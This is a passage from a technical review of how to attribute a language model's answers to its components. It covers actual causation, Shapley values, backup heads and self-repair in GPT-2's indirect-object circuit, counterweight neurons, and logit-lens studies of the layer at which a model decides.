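Single removal measures how much the answer depends on a component when everything else is in place. Responsibility measures how close the run was to one in which the component would have been critical. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes it as a "degree of necessity". Of the three, only Shapley values always add up to the total. The responsibilities add up to 1.5 in the first case and to 6 in the 6–5 vote, so a responsibility of 1 doesn't mean that a component acted alone.

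The numbers don't identify a single cause in the first case, and no fair measure could, because the three components are interchangeable. In the second case, all three measures rank A first. The same review reports that, in a game where people shared responsibility for a group's result, Chockler and Halpern's model predicted people's judgements better than the plain counterfactual test did. This is evidence about how people use the word, but it doesn't show which measure suits a network.

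The Shapley value also handles preemption badly. In the network with the backup, a and t can each produce the answer, alone or together, so each gets 1/2, although t had no effect in the actual run. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure with an imaginary bank that checks the credit of men and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, splits the responsibility about evenly between her gender and her credit, which the bank never checked. Halpern's definition identifies her gender as the cause, because it can hold fixed the fact that she did not fail a credit check.

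### The cause of what, compared with what

Even a clear verdict holds only for a particular rival token, because both direct contributions and the effects of interventions depend on which token the answer is compared with. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) uses two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the rival is the intermediate step, Simba. In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, Yavuz chose 12 neurons per question and overwrote their activations at the last position with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate name above the answer. Overwriting 12 random neurons never had this effect.

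Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 8 of the 28 cases, patching a single neuron was enough to change the preference. By the but-for test, that neuron was a cause of the answer, relative to this rival and these replacement values. Changing the preference on the *Lion King* question required patching at least four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model.

But a positive result did not show that a subset was the only cause. In 17 of the 28 cases, changing either of two subsets with no neuron in common changed the preference. This is the opposite of overdetermination, because the answer depended on both subsets, as a fire may depend on both a match and dry wood. Such pairs appeared in 13 of the 15 cases where the original margin was below 4 and in 4 of the 13 above it, although Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results. Using values from an unrelated two-step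 question also removed most of the margin in the typical case, so part of the effect was general disruption.

The measured effect of a component also depends on what replaces its activation. In a separate test on capital cities, Yavuz found 12 neurons in a smaller model whose removal cut the margin by 27%. Replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the neurons had nearly the same activations on every question. The model's answer, Paris, depended on these activations, but there was no evidence that they carried any information about Paris.

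In Halpern's definition, whether one component counts as part of a cause can depend on the values allowed for another. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, gives the example of a man who receives half a lethal dose of poison from Jane and a full dose from Julie. Similarly, one component in a network might add 0.5 and another 1 to an answer that needs a total of 1. If the researcher can set the larger output to zero, that change alone removes the answer, so the smaller component isn't part of a cause. But if the researcher can only replace the larger output with its average, say 0.5, the answer changes only when the smaller component is removed too, so both are parts of the cause. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's status should depend on what Julie might have done, and prefers to count every causal contribution. This avoids the problem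 but makes the list of causes much longer.

Whether a component is a cause also depends on how finely we divide the network. In the overdetermination network, the later block contains two neurons, h_1 = ReLU(a_1 + a_2) = 2 and h_2 = ReLU(a_1 + a_2 − 1) = 1. If we treat the block as one part, only the pair a_1 and a_2 is a cause. If we treat h_1 and h_2 as separate parts, we can hold h_2 at 1 and remove a_1. Then h_1 falls to 1 and y falls to 0, so a_1 is a cause by itself. Halpern finds the same effect in the forest fire example after adding variables for how the fire started, and defends it on the grounds that including such variables suggests we care about the mechanism.

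### Necessary for everything

Some parts pass the but-for test too easily. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers already understand, the processor of the Atari video game system. They treated three video games as the chip's behaviours, disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time in a simulation, and checked which games still started. Many of the transistors were necessary for all three. Such a transistor is a but-for cause of everything on the screen, so its necessity doesn't explain why a particular image appeared. Even a transistor that only one game needs isn't specific to that game, because it carries out some elementary operation that the game happens to rely on.

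Halpern's definition does not exclude these parts, since it accepts every but-for cause. Specificity is an additional requirement, and researchers can test for it by checking what else breaks when the parts are removed. Li and Subramani (2026) did this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five language models. For each task, they found the parts that scored highly on at least half of the examples, set them to zero, and compared the resulting loss of accuracy with the loss from removing another task's parts.

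The result depended on the size of the parts. When the parts were heads and whole MLP blocks, removing a task's own set reduced accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than removing another task's set, depending on the scoring method. When the parts were neurons, the difference was 29.4 or 26.8 points. But the high-scoring neurons varied from one example to the next. Only about 4% of those for a typical example belonged to the task's common set, compared with 78% to 89% of the high-scoring heads and blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks, belonged to the sets for all six tasks, so they seem to be needed for every task rather than specific to one.

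One exception was the heads and blocks found only in the addition set, which were fairly specific to addition. Removing them destroyed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. So a large component can be specific to a task, but being necessary for the task is weak evidence of specificity on its own.

### How many causes do single tests miss?

Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that redundancy is rare in everyday life but very common in neural networks, so testing one component at a time systematically misses causes. An MLP block has thousands of neurons acting at once, and some probably have similar effects. Developers can also remove many of a network's weights, or train a smaller network to imitate it, without losing much performance. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political ones, both feeding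 a third that predicts the names of countries. If the third neuron is near its maximum activation, removing either of the first two changes little, and a researcher may conclude that neither matters.

Researchers have already found backup components in language models, which Mueller can cite as examples of preemption. Mueller writes that single ablations would find the component that acts and miss its backup. That is true if the backup only partly compensates for the ablated component. In the small network above, the backup completely replaces component a, so single ablations miss both.

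Dependence can also fail to carry along a chain. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but the hiker does not survive because of the boulder. Likewise, a component may affect a later component that affects the answer, yet have no effect on the answer itself. An analysis that measures only effects on the output can miss such components, as Mueller shows in Pythia 70M, a small language model that continues numbered lists. An earlier analysis, which measured effects on the output, had found a part in layer 3 that promotes the next number, but had found nothing feeding into it. Mueller measured effects on that part instead and found earlier parts that detect single numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences.

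Mueller argues that missing a few causes matters even when there are many candidates, because the misses are not random. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, testing one component at a time will miss those kinds in particular. Effects in networks come in degrees, so one could object that a partial cause still shows up as a small effect. Mueller replies that researchers usually discard effects below a threshold, which brings back the all-or-nothing problem.

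The second objection is stronger than this reply suggests, and Mueller concedes much of it. Researchers had not yet found simultaneous overdetermination in large language models, and when several components push in the same direction, their effects usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. Whether a study detects that effect depends largely on the outcome it measures. Suppose three components each add 2 to a margin of 5 and the rest of the network subtracts 1. If nothing else reacts, removing any one of the three lowers the margin to 3, so a study that measures the margin detects all three, while one that records only whether the answer is still "Paris" detects none. The answer can therefore be overdetermined, like the result of an election won 11–0, even when the margin is not.

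Mueller recommends testing whether a component is enough as well as whether it is needed. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, turned this into a method. They sort the connections into a component into three types:

- AND: the component needs all of its inputs.
- OR: any one input is enough.
- ADDER: each input contributes separately.

Removing a single input exposes AND connections but misses OR connections, because the other inputs still suffice. Restoring a single input in a run on an altered prompt does the reverse. Both tests detect ADDER connections. The combined method found all three types in GPT-2 small when the model had to complete a sentence with the right person's name. Almost all OR connections came from components with the same function, as expected if those components are redundant. ADDER connections contributed much more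 to the output than the other two types, which fits Mueller's concession.

This is decent evidence that single removals miss real causes in a small language model, but it doesn't establish how many. One search method found the three types in nearly equal numbers, while another found far more ADDER connections. The two tests also can't distinguish overdetermination from preemption, because in both small networks above, removing one input changes nothing and restoring one brings the answer back.

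### Computing actual causes

Halpern's definition requires equations for how every variable depends on the others, and for a transformer we have them all. But the search for a cause is difficult because it has to consider every set of components as a possible cause and, for each one, every set of other components to hold fixed.

Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, made the search faster by ruling out whole groups of combinations at once. Their program finds every minimal cause of a prediction for networks with up to 28 yes-or-no input variables, within three minutes per case. In 68.7% of cases there was more than one minimal cause. These causes are facts about the input, such as a loan applicant's income, not parts of the network. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026)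 applies the same theory to failures of whole systems, including a car with a neural controller. Extending the exact search to components would be a large step, because even at a single position gpt-oss-120b has 2,340 heads and MLP blocks, which have about 10^704 subsets.

Urbaniak and colleagues avoid the full search by sampling. They randomly draw possible causes and sets of variables to hold fixed, and score each candidate by how much changing it affects the outcome on average. Under conditions they specify, the score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause. However, sampling can miss a dependence that appears only when a rare combination of variables is held fixed, and in the worst case finding it takes as much work as the full search. Their tests include synthetic models, a simulated epidemic and a property valuation model.

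Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017), in *What caused what?*, proposed a measure that considers all alternative states together and allows several elements to form one cause. They meant it for artificial neural networks among other systems, but the network they analysed was a toy image classifier. Researchers studying the components of full-size language models still rely on partial searches, such as Oskin's, which found small sufficient sets. A partial search can show that one set of components matters, but it can't rule out that other sets do too.

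## What happens when a suspected component is removed

In the small network with a backup, removing the component that produced the answer did not change the answer. Researchers have found a similar effect in GPT-2 small, on a task simple enough that they could identify many of the attention heads involved.

### The indirect-object circuit

The task is to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the competing answer is "John", the name that appears twice. GPT-2 small gets about 80% of such prompts right, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

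Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained this behaviour with a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others, called S-inhibition heads, use this information at the last position to steer the model away from "John". Heads called name movers attend to "Mary" and write that name to the output. The circuit also includes backup name movers, which contribute more to the output when the main name movers are missing. Negative name movers make the model less likely to output the name the others promote, like the brake heads in the label task.

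In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of removing these heads. In the intact model, the margin of the right name over the wrong one averages 2.57. Setting the three main name movers to zero lowers it by only 0.28. The table compares this with the effect of removing the eight backups, and of removing both groups together.

| Heads removed | Drops from removing them one at a time, added up | Drop from removing them together |
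|---|---|---|
| 3 main name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven components together does 1.9 times as much damage as the eleven separate removals added together. For random groups of the same size, the two figures are about equal. Either group can largely make up for the loss of the other, but removing both has a larger effect. Even with both removed, the average margin is 1.27, and the model picks the right name on 71% of prompts.

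The eight known backups supply only about half of the compensation. In the intact model, the main name movers directly add 2.52 to the margin, the backups add 0.57, and the other 133 heads together subtract 0.77. With the main name movers gone, the backups' direct contribution rises by 1.11 to 1.68, and that of the other heads rises by 1.17 to 0.39.

These figures also give a better idea of what the name movers did in the intact run than plain removal does, since plain removal makes them look almost irrelevant. If everything else had stayed the same, the margin without them would have been about 0.05 on average, and the model would presumably have preferred "John" on many prompts. Halpern's definition allows us to hold the other components at their actual values, so on those prompts the three heads contain an actual cause of the answer.

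### Earlier work on self-repair

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied factual recall and found that when they ablated an entire attention layer, another compensated. They also found late MLP layers that make the leading token less likely. Both effects appeared even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout would have been an obvious explanation because it encourages backups to develop.

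Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, traced part of self-repair to normalisation, whose divisor usually shrinks after an ablation. They traced another part to a few late MLP neurons that counteract an earlier head's output, and do so less when that head is ablated. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

These studies removed a component and then looked for what changed. In 2026, Gong and colleagues published a systematic way to find backup components, and a paper by another group argued that the supposed backups were responding to the main component all along.

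### Finding backups by removing the main heads first

The method of Gong and colleagues, conditional co-ablation, starts from a set S of main components that the researcher already knows. It then scores every other component u in five steps:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits, z_0.
2. Remove u alone and record the change, d_u = z_0 − z_u.
3. Put u back, remove all of S, and record the logits, z_S.
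4. Remove u as well and record the further change, d_(u|S) = z_S − z_(S+u).
5. Compare the sizes of the two changes:

score(u) = size(d_(u|S)) − size(d_u)

The size of a change in the logits is its variance over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by the probability the intact model gave it, averaged over prompts. A change that raises every logit equally therefore has size zero. A component that matters equally with or without S scores zero, however important it is. A backup scores high because removing it does much more damage once S is gone.

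Could a researcher find the backups without removing S? Gong and colleagues prove that this is sometimes impossible if we look at each component separately. They imagine a model with logits

z = z_rest + [q + (1 − q)b] w

where w is a pattern of logits that favours the answer, and z_rest is everything else. The number q is 1 while the main components are in place and 0 once they are gone, and b = 1 is the activation of a backup. A second component, n, also has activation 1 but doesn't appear in the formula at all.

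While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is, so removing b or changing it slightly has no effect. The same is true of n. Any score that depends only on a component's activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it from the intact model must therefore treat b and n alike. But once q is 0, the bracket equals b, so removing b loses the answer, while removing n still changes nothing.

Gong and colleagues tested conditional co-ablation by checking whether it ranked the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small above the other heads. They measured this with ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would score 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, while the best standard attribution method applied to the intact model scored 0.665.

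The new method's advantage is smaller than that comparison suggests. The proof covers only information about one component at a time, and two other measures taken on the intact model did about as well as the new method. The correlation between the size of a head's output and that of the main name movers scored 0.93. The amount of attention a head pays to the indirect object's name scored 0.96, although a researcher has to know what name movers do before thinking to measure it. Also, only four of the eight heads that the new method ranked highest were known backups.

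Other tests support the claim that the method detects a specific relation between heads. Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, matched for depth and for the damage their removal caused, and the ROC-AUC fell to about 0.40. In a separate test, they held the normalisation fixed. The ROC-AUC rose to 0.983 and the backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance, so normalisation can't explain most of the effect in these heads.

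They also tested whether the backups' response keeps the margin from falling further. With the main name movers removed, they froze the eight backups at their outputs from the intact run, so that these heads could not change in response to the removal. The margin fell by a further 0.57. Freezing the method's own top eight heads instead lowered it by 0.90, which suggests that some heads missing from the original list of backups also compensate for the removal.

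The evidence is much weaker outside this circuit. In eleven of twelve tests covering four kinds of main component, the scores agreed with measured repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Gong and colleagues then tested eight other models on continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens. In every model, removing the main heads plus the heads their method selected did more damage than removing the main heads plus random ones. However, an attribution method that uses only the intact model did slightly better on average (6.86 times the damage of random heads, against 6.70). So the evidence that it helps to remove the main heads first comes largely from one circuit in one small model.

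### Counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later components always respond to the main one at a fixed rate, and that many of them counteract it. In their view, removing the main component also removes this opposition, and the result is usually mistaken for a backup switching on. A single removal can't distinguish the two explanations, so the researchers varied the main component's signal in steps.

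Their task is to judge whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the asserted fact. Suppose the main neuron has activation a on the given statement and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m. Ahmad and colleagues set the neuron to

m + λ(a − a′)/2

and call λ the dose. At λ = 1, the neuron has its normal activation. At λ = 0, it carries no information about which of the two statements the model is reading, and at λ = −1 it has the partner's activation, so its signal is reversed.

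Any replacement value corresponds to some dose, including the values researchers use in ordinary ablations. For example, a made-up neuron might have activation 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero gives λ = −2 on the true statement, which more than reverses the signal, and λ = +2 on the false one, which doubles the signal instead of removing it. Replacing the activation with its average over a balanced set of statements gives λ = 0 here, but in real models the average can also give a λ far from 0. For some pairs in the study, it was as far from 0 as 5.1.

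To measure what a later component r contributes at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues hold the main neuron at that dose, replace r's activation with the one it would have on the partner statement, and record how far the margin falls. Call this drop E. It is positive if r supports the right verdict and negative if r opposes it. They found that, to a good approximation,

E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the part of r's contribution that doesn't depend on the main neuron's signal, and γ is the rate at which r responds to it. If γ is positive, r passes the signal on, and they call it a relay. If γ is negative, r is a counterweight.

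One neuron in the last layer of Mistral-7B has an own term of −0.39 and a γ of −0.40. It takes 0.79 off the margin at the normal dose, 0.39 at the neutral dose, and about zero with the signal reversed. A researcher who saw only the normal and reversed results might conclude that the neuron had compensated for the reversal, although its rate of response never changed. The sign of γ also doesn't show whether a component supports the answer overall, since a component that helps less when the main signal is strong is a counterweight too.

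Ahmad and colleagues fitted the law to 81 directions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Most of these directions are single neurons, and the rest belong to attention heads or MLP blocks. All come after a main neuron, and nearly all raise or lower words such as "true" or "fake". The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the directions: 52 counterweights and 16 relays.

This result shows that most of these directions respond to the main signal, but not that the response is exactly a straight line. Lines fitted to three doses explained 65% to 91% of the variance at two doses in between, depending on the model. A quadratic curve predicted the responses at those two doses better, although the curvature was small. The response levels off outside the range from −1 to 1, so the law holds only within that range. The largest reversals in the study occurred outside it. One Qwen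 neuron went from −5.7 to +8.7, summed over the two statements, but only at λ = −7, an activation far from any that the main neurons normally take.

The weights partly predict the slopes, so the slopes are not purely a product of the experiment. The better a main neuron's output vector matched a later component's input weights, the steeper the slope tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. However, the match doesn't predict the slope's sign, and it correlates about as strongly with the component's effect in the intact model as with the slope's steepness.

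Ahmad and colleagues then applied the same method to the indirect-object circuit, treating two of the three main name movers as the main component. Seven of the ten later heads followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. A negative name mover in layer 10 had by far the steepest slope, −0.89. The five backup name movers among the seven had slopes between −0.02 and −0.13, which add up to −0.31. By this measure, most of the apparent rescue consists of one head suppressing the answer less. This fits Gong and colleagues' finding on direct contributions, where about half of the compensation came from outside the eight backups.

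### Whether the two accounts conflict

The proof by Gong and colleagues is compatible with a component being a standing counterweight and still having no effect in the normal run. In the imaginary model used for the proof, the backup contributes (1 − q)b, where q is 1 when the main components are intact. If q could take values between 0 and 1, this contribution would be a straight line with a negative slope, reaching zero at q = 1. The proof is also compatible with predicting slopes from the weights, since that prediction uses the match between two components' weights, which is not information about one component alone.

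The accounts would conflict over a component that responds only once the main signal drops below some threshold. Gong and colleagues also turned the main name movers down in steps of a quarter, and the average damage from removing a backup rose almost evenly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The backups were already contributing to the answer before the name movers were turned down. Both facts favour Ahmad and colleagues' description, although an average over eight heads could hide a threshold in one of them.

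The two studies agree less on individual heads. Gong and colleagues' example of a dormant backup is head 6 in layer 10, whose direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when the main name movers were removed. Ahmad and colleagues measured a slope of −0.012 for the same head, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. Gong and colleagues silenced three heads, while Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal of two, so the results don't contradict each other, but they leave open what head 6 does. Ahmad and colleagues also accept that their results don't rule out components that respond only after an ablation.

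Both accounts imply that the drop after a removal fairly reflects how well the model does without the component, but is a poor measure of how much the component contributed. For the question of responsibility, this matters more than their disagreement.

### One neuron for true and false

Ahmad and colleagues also make the strongest case so far for a single responsible component. In Llama-3-8B, one neuron in layer 18 accounts for 53% of the margin between the right and wrong verdicts. Its output vector raises the scores of "true" and "yes" and lowers the score of "false". In each of the other three models, a pair of neurons accounts for a similar share. Each margin in the table is the sum of the margins on a true statement and its false partner.

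| Model | Main neurons | Normal margin | Margin with their signal reversed | Share of the normal margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 55% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 57% |

The effect is remarkably concentrated, given that Llama-3-8B has more than 400,000 neurons. But the percentages depend on the denominator. The experiment gives the neurons their activations from the partner statement, which reverses their signal instead of removing it. Replacing everything in the run this way would move the margin from 7.78 to −7.78, a swing of 15.56. The Llama neuron produces 4.11 of that swing, or 26%, and the pairs in the other models produce 27% to 28% of theirs. One or two neurons therefore account for about a quarter of the difference between "true" and "false" rather than half,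 which is still a very large share for so few neurons.

The neuron isn't needed for the answer either. When Ahmad and colleagues reversed its signal, the model still gave the right verdict on average for both true and false statements, and the same was true of the pairs. To change the verdict, they had to push the neurons past the partner's activation, up to twice as far from their normal value. So these neurons can control the answer if driven hard enough, but changes within their natural range aren't enough to overturn it in a typical case.

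The source of the rest of the margin is largely unknown. Ahmad and colleagues chose which directions to test by the words each one promotes or suppresses, and they didn't try to account for the whole margin. Counterweights also hide some of the main neurons' influence. After the reversal in Gemma, neutralising one counterweight lowered the remaining margin on true statements from 1.55 to 1.08. The main neurons' share would probably have been larger if the later components had not reacted.

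The result also comes from one task with one prompt template, and from the single position where the model gives its verdict. The task favours a single neuron, because a true-or-false verdict needs only one number that is either high or low. But having two possible answers isn't enough to produce this pattern. The label task in Qwen3-4B also had two, and there the computation was spread across about ninety reader heads.

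Finally, the experiment doesn't show how the neuron gets its information. Before the neuron in layer 18 can respond, earlier components have to retrieve the relevant fact and compare it with the statement, and attention has to move the result to the last position. Setting the neuron's activation by hand bypasses these steps. The neuron passes on the result, but the study doesn't establish that the model computes it there. In the indirect-object task, the earlier stages mattered more than the last one. Removing the S-inhibition heads lowered the margin by 1.31, more than four times the drop from removing the three heads that write most of the answer.

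## Whether one layer can be said to decide an answer

The neuron in Llama-3-8B fell short of deciding between "true" and "false", but a layer contains thousands of neurons and its attention heads, and researchers say that models decide at a particular layer. This can mean that the answer becomes readable in the residual stream there, that the layer computes the answer, or that no later layer can change it. These can be true of different layers. Suppose layer 10 retrieves "Paris" at the position of "France", layer 20 copies it to the last position in a form that the final readout doesn't map to "Paris", and layer 25 converts it into the direction for "Paris". If a head in layer 30 can still suppress the answer, then the model computes it at layer 10, it becomes readable at layer 25, and it can still change until layer 30.

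### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

The usual tool for finding such a layer is the logit lens, which applies the model's final readout to the residual stream after an earlier layer l. Write u_t for the unembedding column of token t, γ for the weights of the final normalisation and ρ_l for the root mean square of h_l. Then

lens logit of t at layer l = u_t · (γ ⊙ h_l) / ρ_l

At the last layer, this is the model's actual output. At an earlier layer, it is the output the model would give if all later layers added nothing at that position.

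Because the stream is a sum, the margin under the lens is the running total of the direct contributions up to layer l, apart from the divisor. "Paris" overtakes "Rome" at the layer where this total becomes positive, but that layer need not have contributed more than any other. For example, if the total starts at −4.5 and every layer adds 1, "Paris" takes the lead at layer 5.

The lens can also miss information that is already in the stream, because nothing forces the middle layers to write in the directions that the unembedding reads. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it shows no interpretable predictions before layer 21, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). That paper introduced a trained version, the tuned lens, which first corrects the stream with a matrix A_l and a vector b_l:

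corrected h_l = (I + A_l) h_l + b_l

Training adjusts A_l and b_l for each layer so that the corrected readout matches the model's final predictions as closely as possible. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained lenses of this kind on eight models. In two models with 32 billion parameters, the trained lens ranked the token the model eventually predicted first about 20% of the time at layer 1, while the plain logit lens almost never did so until the last phase of the network.

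Some of Lombardo and colleagues' early hits are probably just guesses of common tokens, so they don't show that the models had decided a fifth of their answers by layer 1. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) found that early guesses are mostly very common tokens. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the tuned lens's top prediction was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time, and the model later dropped about 80% of those predictions. Those ten tokens make up roughly a quarter of ordinary text, so a lens that always predicted common tokens would often be right.

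Both kinds of lens test whether an answer can be read from the residual stream at a given layer. Comparing that reading with the final output also shows whether the top-ranked answer changed in later layers. Neither the reading nor the comparison shows which component computed the answer, or what the later layers would have done with a different residual stream.

### The hard decision layer

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, make the most direct case that models decide at one layer. They tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets (CommonsenseQA, QASC, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA). Each question had four options, and the prompt ended with an open bracket so that the next token would be an option's letter.

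At every layer, they used the logit lens to rank the four letters. They then took the letter the model eventually chose and averaged its rank at that layer over the 100 questions. Call this average r_l. It is about 2.5 if the order is random and 1 if the eventual answer always leads. The hard decision layer is the one with the largest drop:

hard decision layer = the l for which r_(l−1) − r_l is largest

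(The paper's formula subtracts the other way round, which would pick the largest rise, but its text makes the meaning clear.) The results for CommonsenseQA were:

| Model | Hard decision layer | Average rank just before | Average rank at that layer | Lens accuracy before | Lens accuracy after | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 2.42 | 1.01 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
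| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 2.54 | 1.52 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 2.45 | 1.73 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 1.97 | 1.36 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

The paper describes the accuracies inconsistently. In one caption they are averages over all the layers before and after the hard decision layer, while in another the first is the value at the layer just before it. If they are averages, the jump from 0.26 to 0.87 doesn't by itself show a sudden change. The ranks do show one, because they compare adjacent layers.

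In Qwen, layer 25 had the largest drop on all four question sets. Changing the number of options or fine-tuning the model on similar questions didn't change which layer it was. Llama's hard decision layer was 18 on three sets but 23 on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, and fine-tuning returned it to 18. Llama's final accuracy on SuperGPQA was only 0.32, where guessing would give 0.25, so it had little knowledge to base a decision on. With 100 questions, the steepest drop may also have landed on layer 23 by chance. Granite's layer also changed on SuperGPQA, from 32 to 33. The paper's claim that each model has one fixed layer therefore holds in 14 of 16 cases, and both exceptions are on the hardest questions.

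### From a sudden change to a decision

There is always a hard decision layer under this definition, even when the rank falls gradually. If the average rank fell from 2.5 to 1 in 36 nearly equal steps, the layer with the slightly larger step would still be the hard decision layer. The size of the drop is therefore more informative than its location. Qwen's drop on CommonsenseQA is sharp, with the average rank falling by 1.41 at layer 25 out of a possible 1.42.

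An average can also hide differences between questions. In Qwen it hides very little, because an average rank of 1.01 over 100 questions means that the eventual answer already led on 99 of them. In Llama on MMLU-Pro, the average rank at layer 18 was 1.97, so the ranks added up to 97 more than if the eventual answer had led on all 100 questions. Each question where it was behind can add at most 3 to that excess, so it must have been behind on at least 33. Saying that Llama decided at layer 18 would be false for those questions.

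Ranks also don't show how far ahead the top letter is. If the four letters have almost equal logits before layer 25, a small change at that layer is enough to put them in order, and the later layers could supply most of the final margin. The paper reports ranks and accuracies, which can't distinguish a small change from a large one. Measuring each layer's direct contribution to the margin would show how much layer 25 added.

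The study's main gap is that it includes no causal intervention. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal didn't ablate the hard decision layer, patch its output or stop the model there. They suggest that developers could remove the later layers, up to 44% of them in Llama, and keep competitive accuracy on multiple-choice questions. But Llama's lens accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 0.63 after layer 18 to 0.80 at the end, so the later layers improved accuracy. Qwen's lens accuracy also rose, from 0.57 after layer 25 to 0.77 at the last layer, when the options had roman numerals instead of letters.

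### Choosing an option and naming its letter

A multiple-choice question requires the model to find the right option and then produce its letter. The lens in this study tracked only letters, so it could not detect when a model had chosen an option but not yet matched it to its letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found evidence that Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B choose the option before they match it to a letter.

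Linear classifiers, called probes, were trained to predict the winning option from the residual stream. At the line break after the last option, before the prompt asks for an answer, the probes could identify the winning option in the middle layers. At the words that introduce the answer, they became accurate only in later layers.

To find out what the probes were detecting, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters but kept the options in the same order. At the line break, the probes could still predict the position of the winning option in the middle layers, but no longer its letter. Near the end of the prompt, the result was reversed. So the models seem to choose an option soon after reading the list and attach the letter later.

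Wong and colleagues found that patching only the part of the stream that the probes read had almost no effect at the line break after the last option, but a large effect at the final open bracket. So the winner's identity was readable at the line break, but in a form that didn't control the answer there. Replacing the whole vector at the line breaks after individual options had a much larger effect. When they matched vectors by the content of the options, this restored between 70% and 102% of the difference in the correct letter's logit. Much of what determines the letter is therefore already present at earlier positions, though not entirely in the form the probes detect.

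These models were different from the ones in the hard decision study, although they came from the same families. If Qwen3-4B works the same way, layer 25 is probably where the letter reaches the last position. Its role would then resemble that of the late copier heads in the label task, which write an answer that other heads have already computed.

Gupta and colleagues found a more gradual transition in four older models. By about the middle of the network, the valid answers to a multiple-choice question had moved to the top of the tuned lens's ranking. In Pythia-6.9B, the top-ranked letter kept changing in later layers. In a causal test, they copied the stream at the last position from a sentiment question, where the valid answers are "positive" and "negative", into a run on a question with lettered options. The model still answered with a letter when they copied from an early layer, but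 it answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied from a layer after the transition. This is good evidence that the stream at the last position determines the set of possible answers from the transition onwards, but it doesn't identify which layer determines whether the model answers A or B.

The relevant choice may even come many tokens earlier if the model reasons in writing before it answers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, applied the logit lens after each step of written reasoning and counted the model as committed once the correct answer's probability passed 0.3. They compared this signal with whether the text had already stated the answer, and across nine models the two agreed on only 61.9% of steps. In the most common mismatch, the model kept reasoning after the signal had stabilised. In such cases, the layer that makes the answer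 the top prediction at the last token may only be repeating a result from much earlier in the text. The hard decision study avoided this problem by making the models answer immediately.

### Deleting and swapping layers

If a layer decides the answer, deleting it should usually change the answer. To delete a layer, researchers leave out its attention and MLP outputs at every position, so the residual stream passes unchanged to the next layer. *Transformer Stages* (Kowshik and Loftus, 2024) summarises experiments by Vedang Lad, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark on five models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters. The models kept up to 95% of their accuracy after Lad and colleagues deleted a layer or swapped two adjacent ones. Both changes had little effect in the middle layers but a larger effect in the first and last layers.

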